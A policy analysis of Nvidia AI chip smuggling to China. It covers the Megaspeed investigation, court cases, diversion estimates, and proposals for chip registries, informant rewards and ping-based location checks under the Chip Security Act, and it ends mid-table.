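The most damaging delay probably came in spring 2025. According to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation, Megaspeed completed most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. By then, the Commerce Department had been investigating for at least three months. Tom's Hardware also reports that in late 2024, BIS inspectors in Malaysia found that servers supposed to be running were still in shipping crates.

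Servers still in crates are weak evidence of smuggling, because they may have been waiting for a building. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* places the boxed orders at a technology park where construction was under way. But the crates were a good reason to ask for Nvidia's sales records at once, and to question further large orders until the first servers were installed. Faster reporting would not have helped much here, because officials were already suspicious and slow to act.

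Deliveries to Megaspeed may have continued after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed had ceased all purchases by mid-2025, but the customs records behind Bloomberg's investigation show another batch arriving that November. The batch could have come from an earlier order or through another seller. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), former export-control official Chris McGuire has asked whether the stop covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries, and the joint statement does not answer that question.

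### The missing 50,000

Bloomberg compared customs records of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count of the company's hardware. The Malaysian and Indonesian records, compiled by the data company Big Trade Data, showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

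Some or all of the difference could have an innocent explanation, because chips in storage, or chips that arrived after a visit, would appear in the customs count but not in an inventory of data centres. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips matched the shortfall. In mid-November 2025 the company said the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

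The published figures are also hard to reconcile. More than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older ones. Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If the 86,000 figure came from the same visits, about 80,000 of those chips must have been older ones, which is more than the customs records show arriving. Either some imports are missing from those records, or Nvidia's two figures cover different places or dates. The gap of 50,000 therefore justifies further investigation but should not be read as a count of smuggled chips.

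Nvidia's records alone could not have settled the matter, because the company sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. This is presumably why Commerce also asked about indirect sales. A seller also has a commercial interest in clearing its customer, so an overseer needs an independent count, such as one from customs records, to compare with the seller's.

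A serial number identifies a particular machine, whereas totals can match by chance. In November 2026 Bloomberg found a serial number in a Chinese lender's filings, where a company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai as security for a loan. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* says reporters identified the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, by entering the number in a public warranty database. Gigabyte declined to name the first buyer, so they could not trace the rack further. The data centre has links to Megaspeed and its former chief executive, but Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to it.

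### What Singapore could not obtain

Singapore opened its own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. For four months, Singapore and the United States were both investigating Megaspeed, but according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June, the day of the BIS check.

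The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. To find out, they needed records from the countries where the servers started and finished. Singapore asked the United States for help getting information from Supermicro, a Californian server maker, first at a meeting on 7 July and then repeatedly from September 2025. In November 2026, Singapore said it had still received little.

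In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of offences by the former chief executive over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

Singapore's difficulty, from its own point of view, was missing data. The sales records were in another country, and Singapore could not compel their release. It is unclear how much the records would have revealed about Megaspeed. Sources cited in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* say investigators were tracing Supermicro servers that Megaspeed had ordered. But Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer or an end user of its products, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

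### The reported halt and the blacklist

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents investigating Megaspeed, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and told Kessler about the email, and he answered that they should handle the case by the book. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the investigation, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause it. Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* (2026) dates the halt to late 2025.

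The joint statement doesn't mention the email or a halt. It says only that Justice took the lead after the June check. Both accounts can be true, since a criminal investigation may continue after the agency that began it stops its own work. The public cannot tell how much work went on in the following year. Prosecutors sent Nvidia subpoenas in late 2026, about a year and a half after Commerce first asked for its records. Novostimira's *Контрабанда чипів Nvidia до Китаю* reports that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness and that the inquiry may end without charges.

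Commerce could have added Megaspeed to its Entity List without waiting for the criminal case. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule adding Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any occurred. Officials therefore didn't need to prove smuggling. RedState, a partisan outlet, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Commerce "has the pen" and reports that, by his account, four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. Senator Cotton's office (2025) sent Commerce a public letter about the company on 13 October 2025, 406 days before the listing.

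Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect. That could justify waiting until June 2025, but hardly after that, because BIS had by then interviewed the chief executive in person. Commerce has not explained the delay. The public record suggests that for most of the time between the check and the listing, the government was slow to act, or was blocked from acting, on information it already had.

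The listing's effect is disputed. McGuire argues that it omits a designation needed to cover foreign-made chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that Commerce will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default.

### Cases that reached a prosecutor

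In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*). In the indictment, as described in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, and specifically that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI thinks the front company is not Megaspeed.

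In July 2026, Singapore's police announced fraud charges against three companies in the Aperia group. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports the allegation that Aperia's officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers. The charges do not mention Megaspeed.

| Case | First shipment or alleged offence | First known official suspicion | Charges |
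|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Imports from 2023; diversion not established | 2024 | None announced by early December 2026 |
| Supermicro | By April 2025 | BIS hold on shipments to the front company; date unclear | March 2026 |
| Aperia | November 2023 | Probably February 2025, when Singapore opened its wider investigation | July 2026 |

If the Aperia case did come out of the February 2025 investigation, suspicion took about 15 months to arise and charges took another 17. In the Supermicro case, charges came at least ten months after the shipments that prosecutors describe. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the BIS hold and the indictment. A hold is useful even if it isn't public, so a late indictment does not mean that officials let shipments continue in the meantime. But speed matters a great deal in a scheme this large. At the alleged rate of $510 million in two months, a smuggler could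 move about $630 million more in the 75 days that a quarterly report takes to arrive on average.

According to the joint statement, 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration. These cases are a biased sample of all diversion, because they include only schemes that somebody noticed and could document well enough to take to court. Undetected schemes have no detection date, so average lags from court cases make detection look faster than it is. If Epoch AI's central assumption is right and only a quarter of diverted chips ever come to light, the typical diverted chip is never detected.

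### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. The trackers can let officials follow a diversion as it happens. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* adds that the practice covers only selected shipments under investigation, and that its extent is unknown. Nvidia says it does not install secret trackers in its products.

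A tracker can nearly eliminate recording and reporting delays, but only after an official has decided which shipment to follow. It does not shorten the months before officials first become suspicious. Officials generally also need a warrant or the shipping company's consent to use a tracker, so they could not easily track every crate.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Outside researchers have tried to measure diversion beyond the court cases. In a study published on 9 September 2026, C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about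 $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip H100 server.

C4ADS presents these counts as minimums and gives no range for the total. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. When the study appeared, the purchases were about seven to 14 months old, and some of the shipments were more than two and a half years old. Each had been recorded long before the study, so much of the delay must have come from publishing, finding and interpreting the records.

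Epoch AI's study, published on 29 April 2026, uses two methods to estimate the whole trade in 2024 and 2025. The first starts with alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected schemes. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of schemes are detected, with a median of 25% (a footnote gives the upper figure as 60%). The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

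The second estimate starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies an estimated number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors. This gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

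The two medians are close, but both ranges are very wide, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. The first estimate also depends heavily on two unproven cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), which together make up 89% of the alleged total. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips were diverted. If investigators find all 50,000 in Malaysian warehouses, the estimate based on alleged cases should fall.

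The diversions that Epoch AI's estimate covers ranged from four months to more than two years old at publication. A government can use the estimate to judge how large the problem probably is, but not to identify which shipment to stop.

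## Proposals to register chips and reward informants

Bloomberg's reporters could trace the rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer by its serial number, but not to its first buyer. A chip registry would make buyers traceable by listing each controlled chip's serial number, its owner and the site where it is kept. Anyone who resold or moved a chip would have to report the change. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, BIS could immediately look up its last registered owner.

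### From a registry to a notification rule

Grunewald and Aird's *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023) proposed that exporters and resellers send BIS the serial number and model of every chip they ship, along with its end user and the building meant to house it. A 1996 rule on exports of high-performance computers, which has since fallen out of use, provided a precedent. Later the same month, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed adding random inspections and having owners report destroyed or lost chips.

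CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes a more limited version, which it says BIS could introduce under its existing powers and budget. Companies would notify BIS when more than 100 items in export category 4A090 changed owner or location and the change involved a foreign party or place. In the main text, whoever initiates the transaction has a month to report it. In the appendix's draft regulation, the previous owner has until the end of the month after the transfer, and items are counted over any three-month period.

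Under the CNAS draft, a company would have 61 days, until 31 August, to report a transfer made on 1 July. The average lag would be about 46 days. BIS already gets faster reports, after 19 days on average, on exempt sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries covered by its November 2026 rule. Those reports give quantities, whereas the CNAS draft requires a serial number for each item. The draft also requires the new owner, the operator of the new site, and the dates on which the transfer should begin and end.

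Whether a sale must be reported depends on what counts as an item. Category 4A090 covers computers and assemblies containing advanced AI chips, so an eight-chip server might count once or eight times. If BIS counted 800 chips, the Malaysian distributor that resold 100 servers on 20 April would have to report the sale by 31 May, and the company that sold them on to Thailand on 11 May would have to report by 30 June. If BIS counted 100 servers, neither would have to report, because the requirement applies only to more than 100 items.

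Small-scale smugglers could stay under the limit without trying. CNAS's own model of smuggling includes shell companies that each buy a few chips from distributors. It also uses a figure from press reports that an average vendor in China sells about 200 controlled chips a year, or about 50 every three months.

The registry would also start empty, because the draft applies only to transfers made after it takes effect. Chips already abroad would enter it when they next moved, if their owners reported the transfer. BIS would need a one-time declaration of existing stock to fill the gap. The registry would also miss chips sold between American companies inside the United States, and a smuggler who then took one abroad would be unlikely to report it.

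### How inspections find missing chips

A chip's registry entry may still place it in Malaysia after a smuggler has moved it to China, so somebody has to ask to see the chip. Under the 2023 plan, BIS would draw serial numbers at random every two weeks and tell the owners to mail those chips, at short notice, to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world. Staff would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and confirm where the package came from, then return the chip within a day or two. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate that owner and previous owners, visit the site or block further purchases.

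The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a data centre's declared jobs. If a share m of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − m)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give inspectors a 95% chance of discovering the loss. In 2023, CNAS accepted a 90% chance, which takes about 230 checks.

With 300 checks, inspectors have about a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss, whether the registry holds one million chips or ten million. But 1% of a larger stock is more chips. In 2023, CNAS put the stock of exported controlled chips at one million, so a 1% loss meant 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. The stock outside the United States may now be around 5 million, based on Epoch AI's world total and its estimate of the American share. Losing 10,000 of those chips would be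 a loss of only 0.2%, which 300 checks would detect 45% of the time. Inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to raise that to 95%.

They could reduce that number by checking risky buyers more often than established cloud companies, as CNAS suggests. If all 10,000 missing chips belonged to a group of risky buyers with one million chips in total, 300 checks within that group would again be enough.

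The formula assumes that an owner can't present a missing chip for inspection. CNAS relies on a deadline too short for the owner to bring the chip back from China. That looks optimistic, because if a chip is small enough to post, a courier can carry it on a flight. Unannounced visits are harder to cheat, but they cost more, and checking 300 chips in one building reveals little about chips elsewhere.

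### The interval between inspections

If chips disappear the day after a round of inspections, BIS can't discover the loss until the next round. The worst-case lag for a loss that the next round catches is therefore the interval between rounds plus the few days owners have to respond. The table assumes 300 checks per round and uses CNAS's 2023 figures of about $200 per check plus $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mostly for 33 staff.

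| Interval between rounds | Worst-case lag | Checks per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 183 days | 600 | $10.9 million |
| Three months | 91 days | 1,200 | $11.1 million |
| One month | 30 days | 3,600 | $11.5 million |
| Two weeks | 14 days | 7,800 | $12.4 million |

Once the staff are in place, moving from six-monthly to fortnightly rounds cuts the worst-case lag by more than 90% and adds only 13% to the cost. For a stock of 5 million chips, monthly rounds of 1,500 checks would cost about $14.4 million.

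CNAS's own, lighter schedule spreads about 460 checks over the year, or 18 every two weeks. Each batch of 18 has roughly a one-in-six chance of catching a 1% loss. The checks would detect half of such losses within eight weeks and 90% within six months.

BIS could do much less with its present staff. In 2021 it carried out about 1,000 end-use checks across all controlled products, about 900 of them after shipment. If it devoted a third of the post-shipment checks to AI chips, it could do one round of 300 a year, with a worst-case lag of a year. CNAS thought a pilot using existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million. Such a pilot would test the method but fall far short of real-time detection.

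In January 2026, the House passed a funding bill with $235 million for BIS, according to Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026). The full programme with monthly rounds would cost about 5% of that amount, or about a fifth of the roughly $55 million that BIS had for export enforcement according to CNAS's 2025 figures.

Slow reports would also make the inspections less useful. If 2% of registered chips change hands or move each month and reports take 46 days, about 3% of entries would be out of date at any time. A round of 300 checks would find about nine chips missing from their registered locations, even if nobody had smuggled any. An honest former owner could name the buyer, and BIS could then contact them. But a smuggler could also name a buyer, and each further inquiry would give the smuggler more time to hide the chips.

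### Objections to a registry

Sellers may object to the paperwork. Grunewald and Aird expect it to take about one full-time employee per exporting company, because large vendors already track their sales in software. CNAS argues that small distributors sell few enough chips to report by hand. These arguments are convincing for sales but less so for moves, since the draft would require a company to report even a move between two of its own buildings. An operator with 100,000 chips abroad might see 5% fail in a year. If it sent them away for repair, it would have to report about 1,250 moves a quarter. BIS could exempt repairs, but smugglers might then pass off their shipments as repairs.

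Trade groups have a broader complaint about chip tracking. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports their view that the chip measures before Congress would discourage export deals and give Chinese competitors more of the market. Grunewald and Aird expect a registry to have the opposite effect, because better enforcement would reduce the need to restrict sales to whole countries. With no registry in place, BIS has since extended its licensing to five more countries, which gives their argument some support.

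False entries are a harder problem. Grunewald and Aird concede that, without inspections and penalties, sellers would have no reason to report beyond a wish to obey the law. A front company might not need to lie at first. It could truthfully register 5,000 chips at a real data centre, pass an inspection, and ship them to China six months later without telling anyone, so the registry would have no record of the shipment.

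Many owners are also beyond the reach of American courts. CNAS replies that BIS can put them on the Entity List and advise Nvidia and its partners to stop supplying them. That threat matters to a distributor that expects to buy chips next year, but not to a shell company set up for one purchase. The registry would still help by identifying the last established company that sold to the shell. BIS could then press that company to explain what checks it had made.

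Grunewald and Aird list knowing where large numbers of chips are concentrated as one benefit of a registry, but the database would tempt spies as much as the quarterly reports BIS proposed in 2024 would. The CNAS draft would have companies email their spreadsheets to BIS, which seems careless for such sensitive information. A secure portal would be an obvious improvement, and BIS could store addresses separately from serial numbers so that one theft did not expose both.

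### Paying for tips

Informants can report things that a registry would not contain, such as a plan to falsify an entry. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department pay people whose information leads to a fine for breaking export rules. An award would be 10% to 30% of the money collected. The department would have 120 days after the bill became law to set up the programme and a secure reporting website. It would have 60 days from each report to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. The bill sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, only a general requirement of urgency and a "reasonable" time.

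An informant could receive between $30 million and $90 million in a case like that of Seagate, the disk-drive maker that BIS fined $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei. The proposal is modelled on a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. CNAS estimates that their tips led to $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. It calculated that range by assuming that awards were 10% to 30% of the penalties, not by counting money recovered.

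Foreigners would be eligible for rewards, which is essential because most violations probably happen abroad. The bill also forbids employers from punishing informants and entitles those who lose their jobs to reinstatement and double back pay. Informants would have to enforce these rights in American courts, which can do little for someone working abroad, such as a warehouse clerk in Malaysia. People can report anonymously, but the department may require their names before paying them.

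The bill has not become law. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and the House held it at the desk without sending it to a committee (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). A House committee had already approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The House does not appear to have voted on either bill by early December. Congressional leaders have cleared three other chip bills for the annual defence package, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* does not name this one among them. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

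### When a tip arrives

The bill covers goods "about to be exported" as well as those already exported, so a tip can arrive before there is any sale to record. If a manager tells a clerk on 1 March to relabel 40 servers as toys for a flight on 10 March, and the clerk reports it the next day, BIS learns of the plan eight days before the servers leave. An export filing, if the smugglers made one, would arrive later and contain the false description. But the department would have until 1 May to decide whether the clerk was credible, so to stop the flight, BIS would have to act much faster than the bill requires.

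BIS can't plan around tips as it can around reports or inspections. A scheme run by a few relatives may never produce an informant, and an employee who knows about a larger one may say nothing until after leaving the company. Compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the most likely to notice a false buyer, generally can't receive an award until 120 days after reporting the problem inside the company. The bill makes exceptions if the company is obstructing an investigation or if disclosure is needed to prevent serious financial harm, but not for harm to national security. If an auditor waited the full 120 days, another 60 could pass before an investigation began.

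The awards might encourage some people to wait. Fines tend to grow with the value of the goods, so an informant could earn more by letting a scheme expand. The bill discourages this by making timeliness a factor in determining the award. It also pays only for information the department does not already have, so an informant who waits may lose the whole award to a colleague who reports first.

A large number of poor tips could slow the response to good ones. The bill requires informants to swear to their information before they can receive an award, and it lets the department bar people who repeatedly send reports it does not find credible. Fines from successful cases would pay for reviewing later tips, but BIS would have to cover the early costs from its own budget.

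CNAS also wanted Congress to allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. About 70% of cases under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, began this way in fiscal year 2022. Such a suit could go ahead even if the Justice Department declined to take it over. The Senate bill leaves out *qui tam* suits, so informants could collect nothing unless the government acted on their tips.

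## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act

Inspecting registered chips takes days and covers only a sample. A much quicker way to check a chip's location is to "ping" it from a computer at a known place and measure how long the reply takes. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass within weeks, would require some form of location check for AI chips sent abroad, but it would also allow methods slower than pinging.

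### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature. A correct one shows that the reply came from that particular chip and that nobody recorded it earlier.
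4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

The signal has to reach the chip and come back in that time, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply 10 ms later, the chip is within 1,000 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 20 ms over fibre. Radio signals travel about 300 km per ms, but a 10 ms reply would still put the chip within 1,500 km.

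Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the server in Singapore, is connected to it by 450 km of cable and takes 2 ms to sign. The reply arrives after 6.5 ms, and the server calculates that the chip is within 650 km. That is more than twice the true distance but still rules out China.

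Such delays can only make a chip look farther away. The owner of a chip in Shanghai can slow its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore rules out that the chip is in China, but a slow one is inconclusive because the network may just be congested. The server can reduce the number of inconclusive results by repeating the test and keeping the shortest time.

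### Several servers, and chips near a border

One reply places the chip inside a circle around the server. With replies to several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. Suppose a chip in Penang, in northern Malaysia, replies to a server in Singapore in 8 ms and one in Bangkok in 11 ms. It must be within 800 km of Singapore and 1,100 km of Bangkok. The two cities are about 1,430 km apart, so the overlap is a lens-shaped area about 470 km wide and 1,200 km long. That area is far too large to identify a building, but it is well outside China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a method by Kohls and Diaz that calculates the most likely position from many such distances.

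The test works badly close to a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a reply to a server there would show that a chip is outside China only if it took less than 1.5 ms. If signing the reply alone takes 2 ms, the test could not show this even for a chip in the same building as the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that satellite positioning could help near borders. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake, so the paper recommends services that authenticate their signals, such as one offered by Europe's Galileo system.

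Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a smuggler could shorten a chip's reply time by renting "dark fibre", spare cable that carries no other traffic. This would mislead software that estimates a chip's location from typical public internet delays, but the formula above would still hold because it already assumes a perfectly direct cable. An overseer should therefore clear chips based only on the physical limit and treat estimates from typical delays as clues.

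The more serious attacks get around the limit set by the speed of light. If somebody extracts a chip's secret key, another computer in Singapore can answer in its place. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that an adversary who takes over a landmark server can report false times. They recommend a dense network of servers near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a declared location. Requiring servers run by different operators to agree would be a sensible addition.

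### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. They estimate that writing the necessary firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip) would cost under $1 million, and that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network would cost 50 cents to $2.50 a year for each of the roughly 5 million AI chips outside the United States. CNAS's plan to have owners mail in 300 chips every fortnight would cost about as much as the top of that range but check only a tiny fraction of the chips.

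Estimates of how soon the method could be ready differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years, and describes its precision as relatively low. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald included it among methods that could be ready in about a year. No accuracy measurements for the H100 prototype appear to be public. Low precision matters little if the only goal is to detect whether a chip in Malaysia has moved to China, but an overseer would still want to know how often the system fails to confirm the location of a chip that is where it should be.

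Nvidia has gone further than a prototype with Fleet Intelligence, software announced in December 2025 that data-centre operators install on their servers. It sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to an online dashboard, which also shows where the chips are. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the underlying technology could estimate which country a chip was in from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia does not appear to have published an error rate for this either.

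The software was voluntary at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

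According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing the software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not given a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations. The software can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper chips, including the H100, it collects readings without that proof.

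The main weakness for near-real-time detection is that BIS may not see the results until it audits the operator. Nvidia presents the software as a way for customers to show BIS where their chips are during an audit, and Tom's Hardware says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user. The dashboard may show within minutes that 1,000 chips have gone offline. But if BIS audits the operator every June and the chips disappear in July, BIS may not find out until the following June.

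### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress had not published the final text of the Act by 5 December 2026. Eastland reports that negotiators made only minimal changes to the three chip bills intended for the defence package, so earlier versions are probably a good guide. The fullest recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered there on 28 June.

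The June text covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that are subject to export controls and designed or marketed for data centres. It exempts ordinary processors, network switches and anything inside the United States. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that someone exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism can be any of the following:

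- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- a ping from a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that Commerce judges capable of showing that nobody has diverted the chips.

Commerce may require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. For example, it could accept an attestation from an American cloud company in Germany and demand a ping from a small reseller in Malaysia. An American company may attest only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

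The table shows the deadlines, with dates that assume the Act becomes law on 18 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the June text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | 16 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days after enactment | 14 September 2027 |
| Final rule and start of the requirement | One year after enactment | 18 December 2027 |
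| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | 18 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce chooses to require them | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, so a chip already running abroad needs no mechanism until someone sells or moves it. If Nvidia keeps selling at its mid-2025 rate and 28% of the chips go abroad, as Epoch AI's customs estimates suggest, it will export about a million more during the year of preparation before the requirement begins. Commerce could reduce this gap in coverage with other powers in the June text. It may verify the location of any covered chip already exported, and may keep what would amount to a registry of every chip's location and user.

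### How soon a company must report a missing chip

The June text sets no deadline in days for reporting suspected diversion. Under it, Commerce's final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the final rule to include such a reporting duty. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to set one up. Rehman also objects that the record of chip locations is optional.

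The wording could greatly affect the detection lag. Suppose a daily ping to a group of chips first fails on 4 March, and the rule gives the owner 14 days to look for a fault and another five to report it. BIS would hear by 23 March. If Commerce leaves out the reporting duty, BIS might not learn of the failure until it asks, even though the server recorded it on the first day.

### From May 2025 to the defence bill

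Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the House version a week later. That version, reproduced on congress.wiki, required location verification within 180 days and did not offer audits or attestations as substitutes. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed audits and attestations alongside the ping. A version offered as an amendment in August extended the deadline to a year.

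The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, also cited a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

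Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so it often carries measures that might not get a vote of their own. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but eight days earlier the Senate had failed to take up its own, according to CRS's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act. The Trump administration had not endorsed the chip bill then.

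On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it. The same day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a vote on a larger package that may contain the defence bill, and said the text might come out over the weekend (Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Government funding runs out on 11 December, which puts pressure on both chambers to pass the package quickly. The president would then have to sign it.

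### How much time a ping saves

The Act's effect on detection speed depends mainly on which mechanism Commerce chooses. The bill describes audits and attestations only as "periodic", so the intervals in this table are examples.

| Mechanism | Example interval | Longest wait for the next check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | One year | 365 days | The owner can prepare if it knows the date |
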